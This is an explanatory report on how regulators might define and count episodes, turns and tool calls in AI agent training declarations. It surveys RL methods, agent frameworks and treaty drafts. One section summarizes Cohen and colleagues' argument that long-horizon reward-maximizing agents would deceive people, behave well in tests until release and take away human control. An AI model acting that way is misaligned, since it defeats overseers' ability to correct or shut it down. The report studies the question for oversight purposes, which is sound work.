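# Defining episodes, turns and tool calls for AI training declarations

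## What a training declaration is and what it would count

A training declaration is an AI developer's statement to a regulator, or to the body that runs an international agreement, describing what a training run consists of. Developers already make such statements about computing power. Some proposals would also restrict or monitor the training of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without a person approving each one. One way to do that is to have developers declare how long their training episodes run and how many turns and tool calls they contain. The terms "episode", "turn" and "tool call" have no settled meanings, so a developer and an inspector can honestly count the same run and get numbers that differ by a factor of a hundred.

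### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one). The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer first adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text people have written. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. In it, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure marks the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model being trained this way is called the policy.

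In a small coding task, for example, a program might contain a function that should return the median of a list but fails on lists of even length. The prompt, which is the text the policy starts from, describes the fault and asks for a repair. The policy only generates text, so it cannot open a file itself. A layer of software called the harness detects requests written in an agreed format, passes them on and inserts the results into the text. The environment is everything that responds to the policy during the attempt and is not itself being trained. In this task, it consists of the files and the test program.

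Suppose that in one attempt the policy requests the file, and the harness inserts its contents. The policy requests a test run, which fails because the function returned 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The policy submits a corrected file and receives a confirmation. It requests the tests again, they pass, and it writes a closing sentence. The record from the prompt to the closing sentence is a rollout. Provisionally, a turn is a stretch of text the model generates before text from outside comes in, and a tool call is a request for something outside the model to run and return a result. By these definitions, the rollout has five turns and four tool calls.

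Next comes the reward. Say the scoring program gives 1 if every test passes at the end and 0 otherwise. A bare 1 does not show whether the attempt was better than the policy's usual standard, so the software compares. In one common method it runs the policy on the same prompt several times, say eight. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average leaves +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. This number is the advantage, and it sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages an output. Each rollout pushes the weights by an amount proportional to

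A × Σ ∇ log p(token | all text before it)

where A is the advantage, the sum runs over the tokens the policy generated, and ∇ log p is the direction of change in the weights that raises a token's probability fastest. Text from the environment stays out of the sum. After the update, the tokens of the successful attempts are slightly more probable in their contexts and those of the failed attempts slightly less.

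Requesting the file in the first turn earned no reward at the time, but the update still reinforces it because a reward arrived four turns later. Training can therefore teach a model to take steps that are rewarded only much later. A setting called the discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, can weaken this effect by counting a reward k steps ahead at γᵏ of its value. If γ is 0.99 and a step is a turn, the first turn in the example receives 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of the final reward. If a step is a token and 400 generated tokens lie in between, it receives 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or under 2%. An inspector therefore learns very little from a declared discount factor of 0.99 without knowing what counts as a step.

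When the discount factor γ is 1, only the end of the episode limits how far back credit for a reward reaches. In textbooks, an episode is one complete run from a starting point to an end, and rewards after that end don't count for anything done before it. In the median task, the episode and the rollout are the same, but they can differ. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the span over which training actually pressures a model to optimize, which can be longer than the unit a developer labels an episode.

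### The case for counting

The best-known argument for why governments would care about these details of training comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell. The article is about long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when they expect A to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US policy organization, Michael Cohen was asked about this definition and named agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons as the central example.

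People can withhold an agent's reward or switch the agent off. If the agent is extremely good at maximizing reward and plans far ahead, anyone able to do either is a threat to its reward, and removing that threat is part of maximizing it. The agent therefore has an incentive to deceive people and take away their control over it if it ever has the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues extend this argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general.

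Cohen and colleagues argue that testing does not solve the problem. Giving an agent a real chance to escape during a test is dangerous, while a safe, simulated chance works only until the agent recognizes the simulation, because it then has every reason to behave well until its release. They conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that the resources for building them should be strictly controlled. Their proposal includes mandatory reporting as well as controls on production.

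The argument has conditions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and a route to taking control must actually exist. In the interview Cohen also granted that some long-term planning agents would be harmless, even magnificent, and that a ban would catch some of them, because nobody can yet tell them apart in advance. A reader who doubts that trained models will come to maximize reward in this single-minded way will find the conclusion much weaker. (Cohen described the language models of 2024 as technically reinforcement learners, though not very strong ones, which owed their strength to imitating human text.)

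The time horizon is the part of this argument that matters for a declaration. Cohen has proposed a design in which an agent works with a person inside a sealed room, and the episode ends before the door opens. The agent might fully understand how its actions affect the world outside, but it has no reason to influence that world because nothing there can change the current episode's reward. If that is right, episode length is one of the few settings under a developer's control that decide whether the argument applies at all. The protection fails, however, if later rewards still feed back into an episode that the log records as ended.

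To help regulators recognize a dangerous agent, Cohen suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources and training regime needed to produce them, with training compute as a crude proxy. Compute is the number of elementary arithmetic operations in the run, usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It measures how much training took place but not how far ahead the agent was trained to plan. A run of questions answered in one response and a run of thousand-step projects can both use 10²³ FLOP. Counts of episodes, turns and tool calls might provide the missing information.

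### A proposal to limit sequences of actions

Osogami (2025), of IBM Research in Tokyo, comes closest to proposing a count of this kind, in a position paper titled *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*. Much of an agent's ability, the paper argues, now comes from computation at the time of use, which a limit on training compute misses. Limiting that later computation instead runs into trouble of its own, partly because it is unclear what a single run is when an agent can store its results and pick them up again. (The same difficulty returns, as later sections describe, for anyone who counts steps.)

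Osogami would treat an agent's behaviour as a sequence of actions (a₀, a₁, …, a_T−1), where T is the number of actions the agent takes before a person steps in. The median repair is the sequence read file, run tests, write file, run tests, so T is 4. Conventional safety research judges an action together with the state of the world in which the agent takes it. Deleting a file, for example, is harmless if a backup exists but may not be otherwise. Osogami considers this approach impractical for risks on the scale of human extinction, since nobody can list or observe all the relevant facts. Osogami proposes dropping the starting state and asking whether the sequence would be acceptable from any state one would normally meet.

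The simplest rule that follows limits how many steps an agent may take on its own. A sequence of actions is acceptable if its existential risk is low and strongly acceptable if the risk is very low. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, sequences of T actions count as acceptable, and the agent may take T steps. The rule assumes that no single action leads to catastrophe from a strongly acceptable state, and that the first T − 1 actions leave the world in such a state. Osogami wants researchers to check both assumptions by experience. When several agents work together, a graph of all their actions replaces the sequence and the graph's size replaces T, which is one of several ways to count a swarm.

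Osogami claims only that the space of dangerous sequences grows with length, not that longer sequences are always more dangerous. That seems a fair basis for a count, but its weak point is the unit. Going from 999 commands to 1,000 adds one command. If an "action" is a finished software project, though, going from nine to ten adds a whole project, and evidence about sequences of nine is a much weaker guide to sequences of ten. Yet under the proposal, developers would define the action space themselves and explain how they measure length. Osogami expects them to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work, and that incentive favours coarse units.

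The paper partly answers this by requiring every action to be safe on its own, and it considers an agent unfit for deployment if its action space is too open-ended to ensure that. Read strictly, this requirement excludes any coding agent with command-line access, since a command line can run nearly any program, but a looser reading allows the coarse units again.

Osogami's limit also differs in timing, because it governs what an agent does in use, while a training declaration records what the policy did in training. Training on long tasks is evidence of long-range ability, but a policy trained on short ones may still run for a long time in a harness that keeps prompting it.

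### What developers must document today

In the European Union, the nearest thing to a training declaration is the Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, as the technology news site The Decoder reported, and is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories complete the documentation when they put a model on the market. They provide the parts about training to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities only on request.

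In the form, a provider describes the main training stages, the methods and what the model is designed to optimize for in a recommended 400 words, and explains its main choices in another 200. It also gives the AI Office the training compute to two significant figures and the training time in days, and states the number of data points. No item covers episodes, turns or tool calls, so a provider could write that it trained the model "by reinforcement learning on coding tasks" without saying how many turns those tasks took.

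In the data-point entry, the provider states its own unit, for example tokens, documents or hours of video. This is honest and easy to fill in, but it makes figures from two providers hard to compare unless they choose the same unit. A form with a line for "number of turns (state your definition)" would have the same problem, and it would be worse if a legal limit depended on the answer.

Treaty drafts would let inspectors see much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full text on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants such development halted. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The lower figure is about a week's work for sixteen H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. Before a run that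 needs approval starts, the party must report all training code, all training data and an estimate of total FLOP. The technical body may request further documents, so it could ask for step counts, though the article does not name them.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training. They chose FLOP because computation is relatively easy to define and measure. They add that numerical caps are common in treaties because they prevent disputes over wording, and cite the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests. Both sides agree on what a kiloton is, but a cap of 150 turns would lead to disputes over what counts as a turn.

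Proposals for international agreements show the same preference. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four contain thresholds, and every numerical threshold is in computation or chip capacity. The outright bans on large training runs start at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Neither the EU form nor any of these numerical thresholds uses episode length or the number of turns or tool calls.

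### False declarations and convenient definitions

Suppose a policy makes 300 tool calls on a task, one at a time, with no message from a person after the prompt. If a developer reports 30 calls, the report is false, and someone checking the logs could discover this. A second developer writes that "a turn is everything the system does between two messages from a person" and reports one turn. That report is true under the developer's stated definition, although the rollout has 301 turns under the provisional definition.

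Existing verification methods mostly address the first developer. Koopmanschap and Barten list two for auditing declared training runs: proving cryptographically what a run computed, and repeating the declared workload to see whether the result matches. Either could confirm that the second developer described the run accurately, but neither could show whether "one turn" was a reasonable description, since the repeated run would again contain one turn by the developer's definition.

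The rest of this report is about the second case. Adversarial reporting means choosing a permitted reading of a definition, or arranging the run, to make the declared number as low as possible. It need not look like cheating, because engineers use these words loosely among themselves, and a company may have counted in its own way for years before any law gave it a reason to choose that method.

### Three tests for a definition

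The three tests that follow come from no published rule or treaty draft; the wording is built for judging the definitions in later sections.

Two honest people who separately apply the same definition to the same rollout should get the same number. Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects on the environment, such as calls to outside software, and leaving out single tokens. In the median repair, submitting the corrected file surely counts. Running the tests briefly occupies a machine but doesn't change the program, and reading the file changes even less. One careful person would therefore report one action, while another would report four.

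**Relabelling does not change the number.** If a developer renames parts of a run or redraws the boundaries in its logs, but the policy generates the same text, receives the same replies and undergoes the same weight updates, the count must stay the same. The definition "count the log entries marked as turns" easily passes the first test but fails this one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses a similar problem in hardware by forbidding parties to break up a group of chips so that it no longer meets the definition of a covered cluster. Packing the four requests of the median repair into one script is a harder case because it changes the text the policy generates, which goes beyond relabelling. A good definition should resist that too, though it may not do so completely.

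An inspector has to be able to check the declared number from evidence the run leaves behind, without relying on the developer's word. "Steps that no employee was watching" is fairly precise, and renaming does not affect it, but a log of the run does not show who was looking at a screen. In reinforcement learning, the rollouts do not exist until the policy generates them, so even a party that hands over all its code and data in advance, as Article IV requires, can declare only the maximum number of turns or tool calls the harness will allow. An inspector can verify the actual counts afterwards only if the developer has kept the rollouts.

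## Deciding where one turn ends

An inspector who has a stored rollout still needs a rule for dividing it into turns. Researchers who train agents, and companies that supply software for running them, divide the same kind of record differently, even though the divisions look obvious in the median repair. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, complain that results are not comparable across papers because some use "multi-turn" for a single question that a model answers with tools, while others use it for a long exchange with an environment.

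### Four sizes of action

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process. The state is the information the policy has before it chooses, the action is what it chooses, and the transition is the rule that produces the next state. The theory does not specify the size of an action, so researchers choose one that suits them.

Suppose a person asks which page of a website produced the most errors yesterday. The policy runs one command to list the log files, a second to count errors by page and a third to look up recent changes to the worst page. Then it writes its answer. It generates 300 tokens in each of these four steps, or 1,200 in total.

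| Formulation | State | Action | Transition | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | The prompt and all text so far | The next token | Adds the token and, after a finished command, the command's output | 1,200 |
| Turn-level | All earlier exchanges and the latest text from outside | The policy's whole response | Adds the response and whatever comes back | 4 |
| Chunk-level | The full history up to the start of the chunk | All tokens up to a tool request or the end of the task | Runs the tool and adds the result | 4 |
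| Whole answer | The prompt | Everything the policy generates before the person sees a reply | None, because the task is over | 1 |

Training software commonly works at the token level, which *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers a poor fit for agents. Some training methods use a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come from a given state. The state usually grows by one token at a time, but after a command it grows by the command's entire output, and a critic that must handle both kinds of change predicts less accurately. *Turn-PPO* therefore treats the policy's whole response as one action. On a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle, its critic-based training worked better with turns as the unit than with tokens.

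The chunk-level version comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on a coding agent called ROME. A chunk runs from one interaction with the environment to the next and typically ends in a tool call. *Let It Flow* uses this unit because most tokens have no effect outside the model, while a whole rollout combines many decisions. Chunks and turns coincide in the log-file transcript, but a response containing two tool requests is one turn that could reasonably be divided into two chunks.

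Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeeUPO* that if a whole response is one action, a task with a single response becomes a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward, with no next state. Software can treat a rollout with tools the same way by giving the entire record one reward and one advantage. The unit matters to Hu and colleagues because mathematical guarantees depend on it. One popular combination of methods provably converges when the task is a single choice but not, in general, over several turns. Their own method treats each turn as a separate virtual agent that makes one choice. Under that description, the log-file transcript has four agents taking one step each, and a developer could report an episode length of one.

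A single run can use more than one unit. Li and colleagues describe an earlier system, ArCHer, that estimates future reward turn by turn and updates the policy token by token. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on how training assigns credit to parts of a rollout, Zhang (2026) warns that tokens, tool uses, memory operations and messages are not interchangeable units. Zhang cites one software engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, so the declared number of "steps" could differ by a factor of about 2,000 depending on whether a step means a turn or a token.

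Often the different units describe exactly the same training. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is their sum:

log p(answer) = Σ log p(token | all text before it)

(Tool outputs again stay out of the sum.) The simple update A × Σ ∇ log p(token) is therefore identical to A × ∇ log p(answer). A developer can describe it as 1,200 actions that each receive advantage A, or as one action that receives A, and each weight changes by the same amount under either description. So a rule that defines a step as "whatever the training algorithm treats as one action" fails the relabelling test.

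The unit does affect training when the software uses a discount factor or a critic, or when it reuses rollouts from a slightly older version of the policy. With older rollouts, the software compares each action's probability under the new and old weights and stops reinforcing changes beyond a limit, often 20%. If each of the 300 tokens in a response becomes 0.1% more likely, each token stays well within the limit, but the response as a whole becomes 35% more likely (1.001³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.35) and exceeds it.

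### Why no step count survives redescription

*Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, by Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999), gave reinforcement learning a general way to treat a long stretch of behaviour as one action, called an option. An option consists of the states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule giving the probability of stopping in each state. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. In a building with several rooms, "walk to the north door" is an option that may take a dozen moves.

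Sutton, Precup and Singh showed that choosing among options is itself a decision process whose actions last for different lengths of time. If an option lasts k steps, its reward is r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ, and the value of the state where it stops is multiplied by γᵏ. The discounting therefore depends on k unless γ is 1. In the log-file task, a developer could define "investigate the errors" as an option covering all three commands and report two steps, one for the investigation and one for the answer.

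Game theorists had a more general result much earlier. In a 1952 RAND Corporation memorandum, *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, F. B. Thompson asked when two game trees describe the same game. A game tree sets out the moves in order, along with what each player knows when moving. The strategic form leaves out the order and lists only each player's complete plans and the outcome of every combination. Thompson identified four changes to a tree that leave the strategic form the same, apart from duplicate plans:

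- Coalescing merges consecutive moves by one player. "Run the tests or stop", followed by "full suite or quick suite", becomes a single choice among stopping, the full suite and the quick suite.
- Interchange swaps the order of two moves when neither player sees the other's choice before moving.
- Adding a superfluous move inserts a choice that makes no difference to the outcome.
- Inflation and deflation change how the tree records a player's knowledge, in places where the player's own earlier choices have already settled the matter.

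Thompson also proved the converse. If two finite trees have the same strategic form once duplicate plans are removed, these four changes can turn one into the other.

This is a problem for counting moves, because every finite game has the same strategic form as a game in which each player picks a complete plan at the start and does nothing else. Even a long game in which players learn new information between moves can be reduced to one move per player. In the log-file task, the policy would do this by writing down in advance what to do after every possible result. If each command has 10 possible results, the plan contains one first command, 10 second commands, 100 third commands and 1,000 final answers. A short program with a few conditions can often replace the full plan.

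Thompson's theorem is about ideal players, who can work out a complete plan without effort. A language model has to generate the plan, and training it on one long plan differs from training it on four responses, each generated in reaction to something. Turn counts can therefore still be informative about a training run. But a task has no correct number of moves, so a drafter has to tie the count to particular events in the record.

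### Four places to cut

A turn can end at a **change of speaker**. This is closest to the everyday meaning, and OpenAI uses it for its coding agent Codex. *Codex App Server* defines a turn as one user request and all the agent work that follows, so the log-file transcript is a single turn. The Codex interface also lets a program add user text to a turn under way, or insert items into the history the model sees, without starting a new turn.

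A speaker rule also depends on who counts as a speaker. Wang and Ammanabrolu use a training template that labels text from the environment as coming from the "user". Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes software that returns tool results in a "UserMessage". If every message with that label starts a turn, the log-file transcript has four turns, and a developer can reduce the count to one by renaming a field.

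**Model call.** A request to a model leaves a clear record, but the number of requests depends on how the harness divides the work. If the policy puts all three commands in one message, four calls become two. If the harness pauses generation after each command, inserts the output and lets the same call continue, there is only one call. A harness can also add calls. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an adventure game with a harness that updated the agent's notes through separate model calls, so there were more calls than game actions.

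**End-of-message token.** Chat models generate a special token to mark the end of a message. Wang and Ammanabrolu use this token as the turn boundary and attach each turn's reward to it, because their environments act on a command only once it is complete. This works for training but is risky in a declaration, because the developer decides when the model learns to produce the token. A harness can stop generation at the closing mark of a command, insert the result and let the model continue the same message. The record then contains one end-of-message token, and therefore one turn, however many commands the model runs.

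**Insertion of outside text.** The provisional definition ends a turn when text that the model did not generate enters its context. Renaming speakers or keeping one call open does not change the number of turns, but changing when outside text is inserted can. For example, a model that issues three commands and then answers takes four turns if the harness returns each command's output before the next command. If the harness holds all output until after the third command, the model takes two turns, because only one block of outside text separates the commands from the answer.

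A simulated user causes problems under all of these rules. Suppose a second model plays a customer and answers three questions from the policy before the policy gives its final answer. The developer can argue that no real user spoke after the opening prompt. If the customer is a copy of the policy, the developer can also argue that "the model" generated all the text and nothing came from outside.

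The table shows how each manipulation affects the count. The cases are constructed for comparison. In the last column, three questions to a simulated customer replace the three commands.

| Rule | Original transcript | Commands batched in one message | Results held back until after the third command | Results inserted into an open message | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of speaker (user requests only) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4, or 1 if only people count as users |
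| Model call | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4, or 7 with the customer's calls |
| End-of-message token | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4, or 7 with the customer's messages |
| Insertion of outside text | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4, or 1 if a copy of the policy counts as "the model" |

Batching commands lowers every count that starts above one, but the policy must then write its second command before it has seen the result of the first. On software repair tasks, Wang and Ammanabrolu raised the number of tool calls they allowed from 10 to 40, and the trained model's success rate rose from 3% to 22%. They also doubled the amount of text the model could work with, so the gain did not come from the extra exchanges alone. Still, the result suggests that a developer who forces a policy to work in a few large batches may end up with a worse agent. This risk gives developers a reason not to batch just to lower their counts, but it is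 smallest on predictable tasks, where the policy can safely write several commands ahead.

### How existing software uses the words

Companies' own documentation uses "turn" inconsistently, which makes it hard for a drafter to borrow a definition from engineers. Anthropic's page defines a turn as a round trip in which the model requests tools, the software runs them and the results go back to the model. In the page's example, a session that repairs failing tests has three such turns, with five tool calls in total, followed by a closing message without any. The page counts this as four turns, but the setting that limits the number of turns counts only those that use tools, so the same session has three turns for the limit. Elsewhere on the page, a user message still waiting when the limit is reached starts "a new turn", and the turn count begins again inside it, so a turn in this sense contains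 turns in the earlier sense.

OpenAI's documentation is similarly inconsistent about what a turn is. *Running agents* counts one run of an agent as one "application-level turn", however many times the software calls the model, and a pause for human approval does not start another. But the same page lists "max-turn limits" among the reasons a run can fail, which would make no sense if each run were one turn. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user describes hitting this limit while an agent was chaining tool calls.

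Frameworks for training agents use these terms differently too. verl, an open-source framework, records each rollout as a single sequence of tokens. verl's *Agent Loop* describes a mask that marks each token the model generated with 1 and each token from a tool with 0. Counting the unbroken blocks of 1s gives the number of turns under the insertion rule, which is four for the log-file transcript. In verl-omni, a related package, the "num_turns" field counts user, assistant and tool messages together, according to *Rollout & Agent Loop*. With one request, four responses and three results, the field would be eight.

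The rLLM framework rarely uses the term "turn". Its basic unit is the step, which is one model call. A trajectory is a sequence of steps that forms a complete interaction, and an episode is one execution of the rollout. The log-file transcript therefore has four steps, one trajectory and one episode. But rLLM's *RL Algorithms for Agents* describes joining the steps into one long trajectory when an agent keeps its full history. An inspector who sees only the joined version has to work out where each step ends.

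OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, comes closest to a neutral vocabulary. It records each operation as a span, an entry with a start, an end and some details. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines operations for calling a chat model, executing a tool and invoking an agent, but none called a turn. The log-file transcript would produce four model spans and three tool spans inside one agent span, and anyone could count whichever kind a rule specified.

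A regulator could not simply require OpenTelemetry logs, because the conventions make message text optional and are still changing. A compliant log can record that a call happened without recording its input or output. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 dropped the separate events for individual messages because they created too many log entries in long conversations. Boyu Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the repository now holding the conventions had no official release as of 21 August 2026. A rule based on the conventions would have to name a version and require message content.

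A company's own logs may not show where its turns begin and end. In February 2026, Codex developers added a permanent identifier for each turn to their log format, along with entries for its start and finish. Chen (2026), in *Commit graph*, explained that software reading the stored sessions could not easily identify these boundaries before the change.

### The events a log must hold

Since these vocabularies differ and may change, a regulator would do better to require records of the underlying events and calculate the counts from them. The following list draws on the fields these systems store and the manipulations described above. No published rule prescribes it.

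- Every token in the order it entered the policy's context, stored as a token number, with a mark showing whether the policy generated it.
- The source of every inserted token, such as a person, a tool, the harness or another model. If the source is a model, the log also identifies its weights.
- The start and end of every model call, the exact context the model received, the tokens it returned and the reason it stopped.
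- Every request for a tool, with an identifier, the arguments, the result, the times at which the request went out and the result came back, and the point where the result entered the context.
- Every removal, replacement or summary of earlier text in the context.
- Every reward and every end-of-episode signal, with its position in the record, and the advantage the update gave to each generated token.
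- Identifiers that connect each call to its rollout and to any model instance that started it.

The log needs token numbers because text alone is not exact enough. As Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agent-R1*, converting tokens to text and back does not always restore the original tokens, since the same letters can split in more than one way. This can shift the boundaries between the policy's actions and change the probabilities that training uses. *Agent-R1* stores each step as a separate record of what the policy saw, what it did, what came back, the reward and what it saw next. The record includes what the policy saw next because the framework can summarize or omit earlier text between steps, so the new context may not be just the previous context with something added.

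Keeping the tokens takes little storage. Rollouts in Zhang's software engineering example average 131,000 tokens, or about half a megabyte each at four bytes per token number. A million such rollouts take about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Saving the entire context again at every call would take far more space, but a developer can avoid this by storing only what changed.

### A wording for "turn"

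The wording below is built from the insertion rule and does not come from a published source:

A turn is an unbroken sequence of tokens that the policy generates in one context. It ends when a token from any other source enters that context, or when the rollout ends. Other sources include people, tools, the harness and every other model instance, even a copy of the policy. Role labels, message boundaries and the division into model calls do not affect the number of turns. Formatting marks do not end a turn if they would be the same whatever happened in the environment.

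Under this wording, the log-file transcript has four turns, even if the harness inserts the results into an open message. The version with a simulated customer also has four, whether or not the customer is a copy of the policy. Two people with the same token record should agree on the number unless they disagree about what counts as fixed formatting. A declaration could settle that by listing the formatting marks in advance.

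Some gaps remain. A harness could pass information to the policy without inserting anything, by using what has happened in the environment to restrict which tokens the policy can generate next. A rule could treat any such restriction as an insertion. A harness could also insert the time after every sentence, which would raise the count without making the task longer. A developer trying to stay under a cap has no reason to do that, but it would distort comparisons between developers.

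A low turn count can also come from a strong policy. Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran two models on the same 303 game tasks, and the stronger model averaged 23.9 turns per episode while the weaker averaged 72.8, probably because the stronger model reached its goals more directly. A developer may therefore honestly report fewer turns as its policy improves during training.

The main weakness of this wording is that the number of turns depends on how often the policy receives outside input, regardless of how much it does in between. Batching the three commands still reduces the log-file transcript to two turns, as does withholding the results. If a declaration also gives the number of tool calls and generated tokens, readers can distinguish two turns with three tool calls and 1,200 tokens from two turns with one tool call and 600 tokens. But this comparison fails if the policy puts all its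 commands into one program, because the declaration may then show only one tool call.

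## Deciding what counts as a tool call

A policy that writes programs can pack hundreds of operations into a single request. The provisional definition of a tool call leaves open whether to count the request or the operations. The definition is also unclear about code that a model runs during its reasoning, before giving any answer.

### Running code inside an answer

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, along with the message format it trained them on. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that each message belongs to a channel. The "analysis" channel holds the model's reasoning, "commentary" holds calls to functions that a developer supplies, and "final" holds the answer the user sees. OpenAI also trained the models to use a Python tool, which runs code in a notebook that keeps its variables between executions.

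Suppose a user asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

1. The model generates some reasoning in the analysis channel.
2. It starts a message addressed to "python", writes a few lines of code and ends the message with a special token that marks a call.
3. The harness detects this token and stops generation. The model does no computation from here until step 6.
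4. The harness runs the code in the notebook, which prints 2666.
5. The harness adds the output to the text, with a label showing that it came from the tool.
6. The harness gives the longer text to the model, which generates the next token as it would after any other text. It may reason further or send more code to the same notebook.
7. The model writes "2,666" in the final channel.

The model makes Python calls in the reasoning channel. In vLLM, a program for running language models, the code that checks the Python tool builds a message from the assistant to "python" and labels it "analysis", the name of that channel. An inspector who counted only messages in the commentary channel would find calls to a developer's functions but miss calls to Python.

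A developer could reasonably call the whole process one uninterrupted answer, because the user sends one message and sees one reply, all the text the model generates belongs to the assistant, and the code is part of the reasoning. Researchers sometimes describe their training this way too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches Wikipedia while it reasons, and they describe the searches and the answer as one sequence. If a declaration defined a tool call as "a request that ends the model's answer", the developer could truthfully report zero tool calls.

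The Python calls can also disappear from the record. OpenAI advises developers to remove the reasoning in earlier replies when a conversation continues. If this also removes the calls, a log that keeps only the latest context will not contain them.

### What current interfaces count

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for programmers, distinguishes a developer's code from built-in tools such as web search. When the model calls the developer's code, the developer's program has to run it and send back the result. OpenAI runs the built-in tools itself, so the model can make twenty searches between one request from the developer's program and the response.

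The same interface has a setting called max_tool_calls. OpenAI counts calls to all built-in tools toward a single limit but excludes calls to the developer's own functions. Llama Stack, which offers a compatible interface, has a setting with the same name. According to *Implement the 'max_tool_calls' parameter for the Responses API*, it covers built-in tools and those connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside services. The limit may also fail in practice. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports setting it to 5 and often seeing more than 100 completed web searches.

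Anthropic has a separate limit for web searches, called max_uses. Symfony's *anthropic server tools*, documentation for a web programming framework, sets it to 3 in an example. Newer versions of the tool run the search from inside a code execution environment, where code filters the results before they reach the model's context. Anthropic adds this environment automatically, so a developer who asked only for web search gets code execution too. Three searches might then count as three tool calls or as more, depending on whether the filtering code counts.

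One message can also contain several actions. Suppose a model operating a computer clicks on a box, types a name, presses Enter and takes a screenshot. OpenAI's interface can list all four actions in one computer call. In Anthropic's *Tool reference*, each action is a separate call, and the developer's software runs the calls in order as a batch. The same behaviour can therefore count as one call or four. OpenAI's file search raises the same problem, because one call can hold several queries.

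The gap widens further with programmatic tool calling, in which a model writes a script that calls other tools. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees stayed within their budgets. With direct calls, the model looks up the employees one at a time, and thousands of expense items enter its context. With programmatic calling, the model writes one script for all 20, which pauses at each lookup until the developer's software supplies the result. The model then receives only the names of the employees who overspent.

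Anthropic marks each of these nested requests with a "caller" field that identifies the script that made it. It already counts each one separately towards its rate limits, although the model's context contains a single request.

A script can also determine which step comes next. One of Anthropic's examples checks a list of servers and stops at the first healthy one, and another reads a file in full if it is small and reads a summary otherwise. With direct calls, the model would make these choices after seeing each result. The script sets them out in advance, which makes it a practical version of the complete plan in Thompson's theorem about games.

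### How far the counts can differ

*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 240 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and ordering groceries, that use simulated online services. It compared direct calls, scripts that start afresh each time, and code in a notebook that keeps its variables. With the notebook, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran about three pieces of code per task, and those made about 60 calls to the services. So a developer could report either about 3 or about 60 tool calls per task for the same work.

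Batching commands can hurt an agent's performance, but scripts avoid much of that harm because a script can use one result to choose the next step. GPT-5.4 solved 19% of the tasks with direct calls, 72% with fresh scripts and 80% with the notebook. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 62% with direct calls and 84% with fresh scripts. A developer may therefore move calls into scripts just to get a better agent, which would also lower the number of tool calls counted from the transcript.

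Mao and colleagues designed these tasks to need many calls, so other tasks may benefit less. In Anthropic's tests on customer service tasks, where each turn makes only one or two calls in sequence, programmatic calling left scores unchanged and cost about 8% more. In Mao and colleagues' tests, very small models also did slightly worse with scripts.

An agent that makes fewer calls is not always more efficient. With direct calls, GPT-5.4 made only about 30 per task, largely because it stopped early and failed. With fresh scripts, it made about 80, some of them to refetch data that an earlier script had fetched and lost.

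### One script that fetches 200 pages

Suppose a policy must count how many of 200 web pages mention a certain chemical. It writes a short Python script that downloads each page, searches the text and prints one number. The transcript (the text in the policy's context) contains one tool call. The sandbox, a closed-off computer system where the harness runs the policy's code, has one new process, or running program. The network carries 200 requests. If the policy had instead requested and read each page separately, the transcript would contain 200 calls and, at 2,000 tokens a page, about 400,000 tokens of web text.

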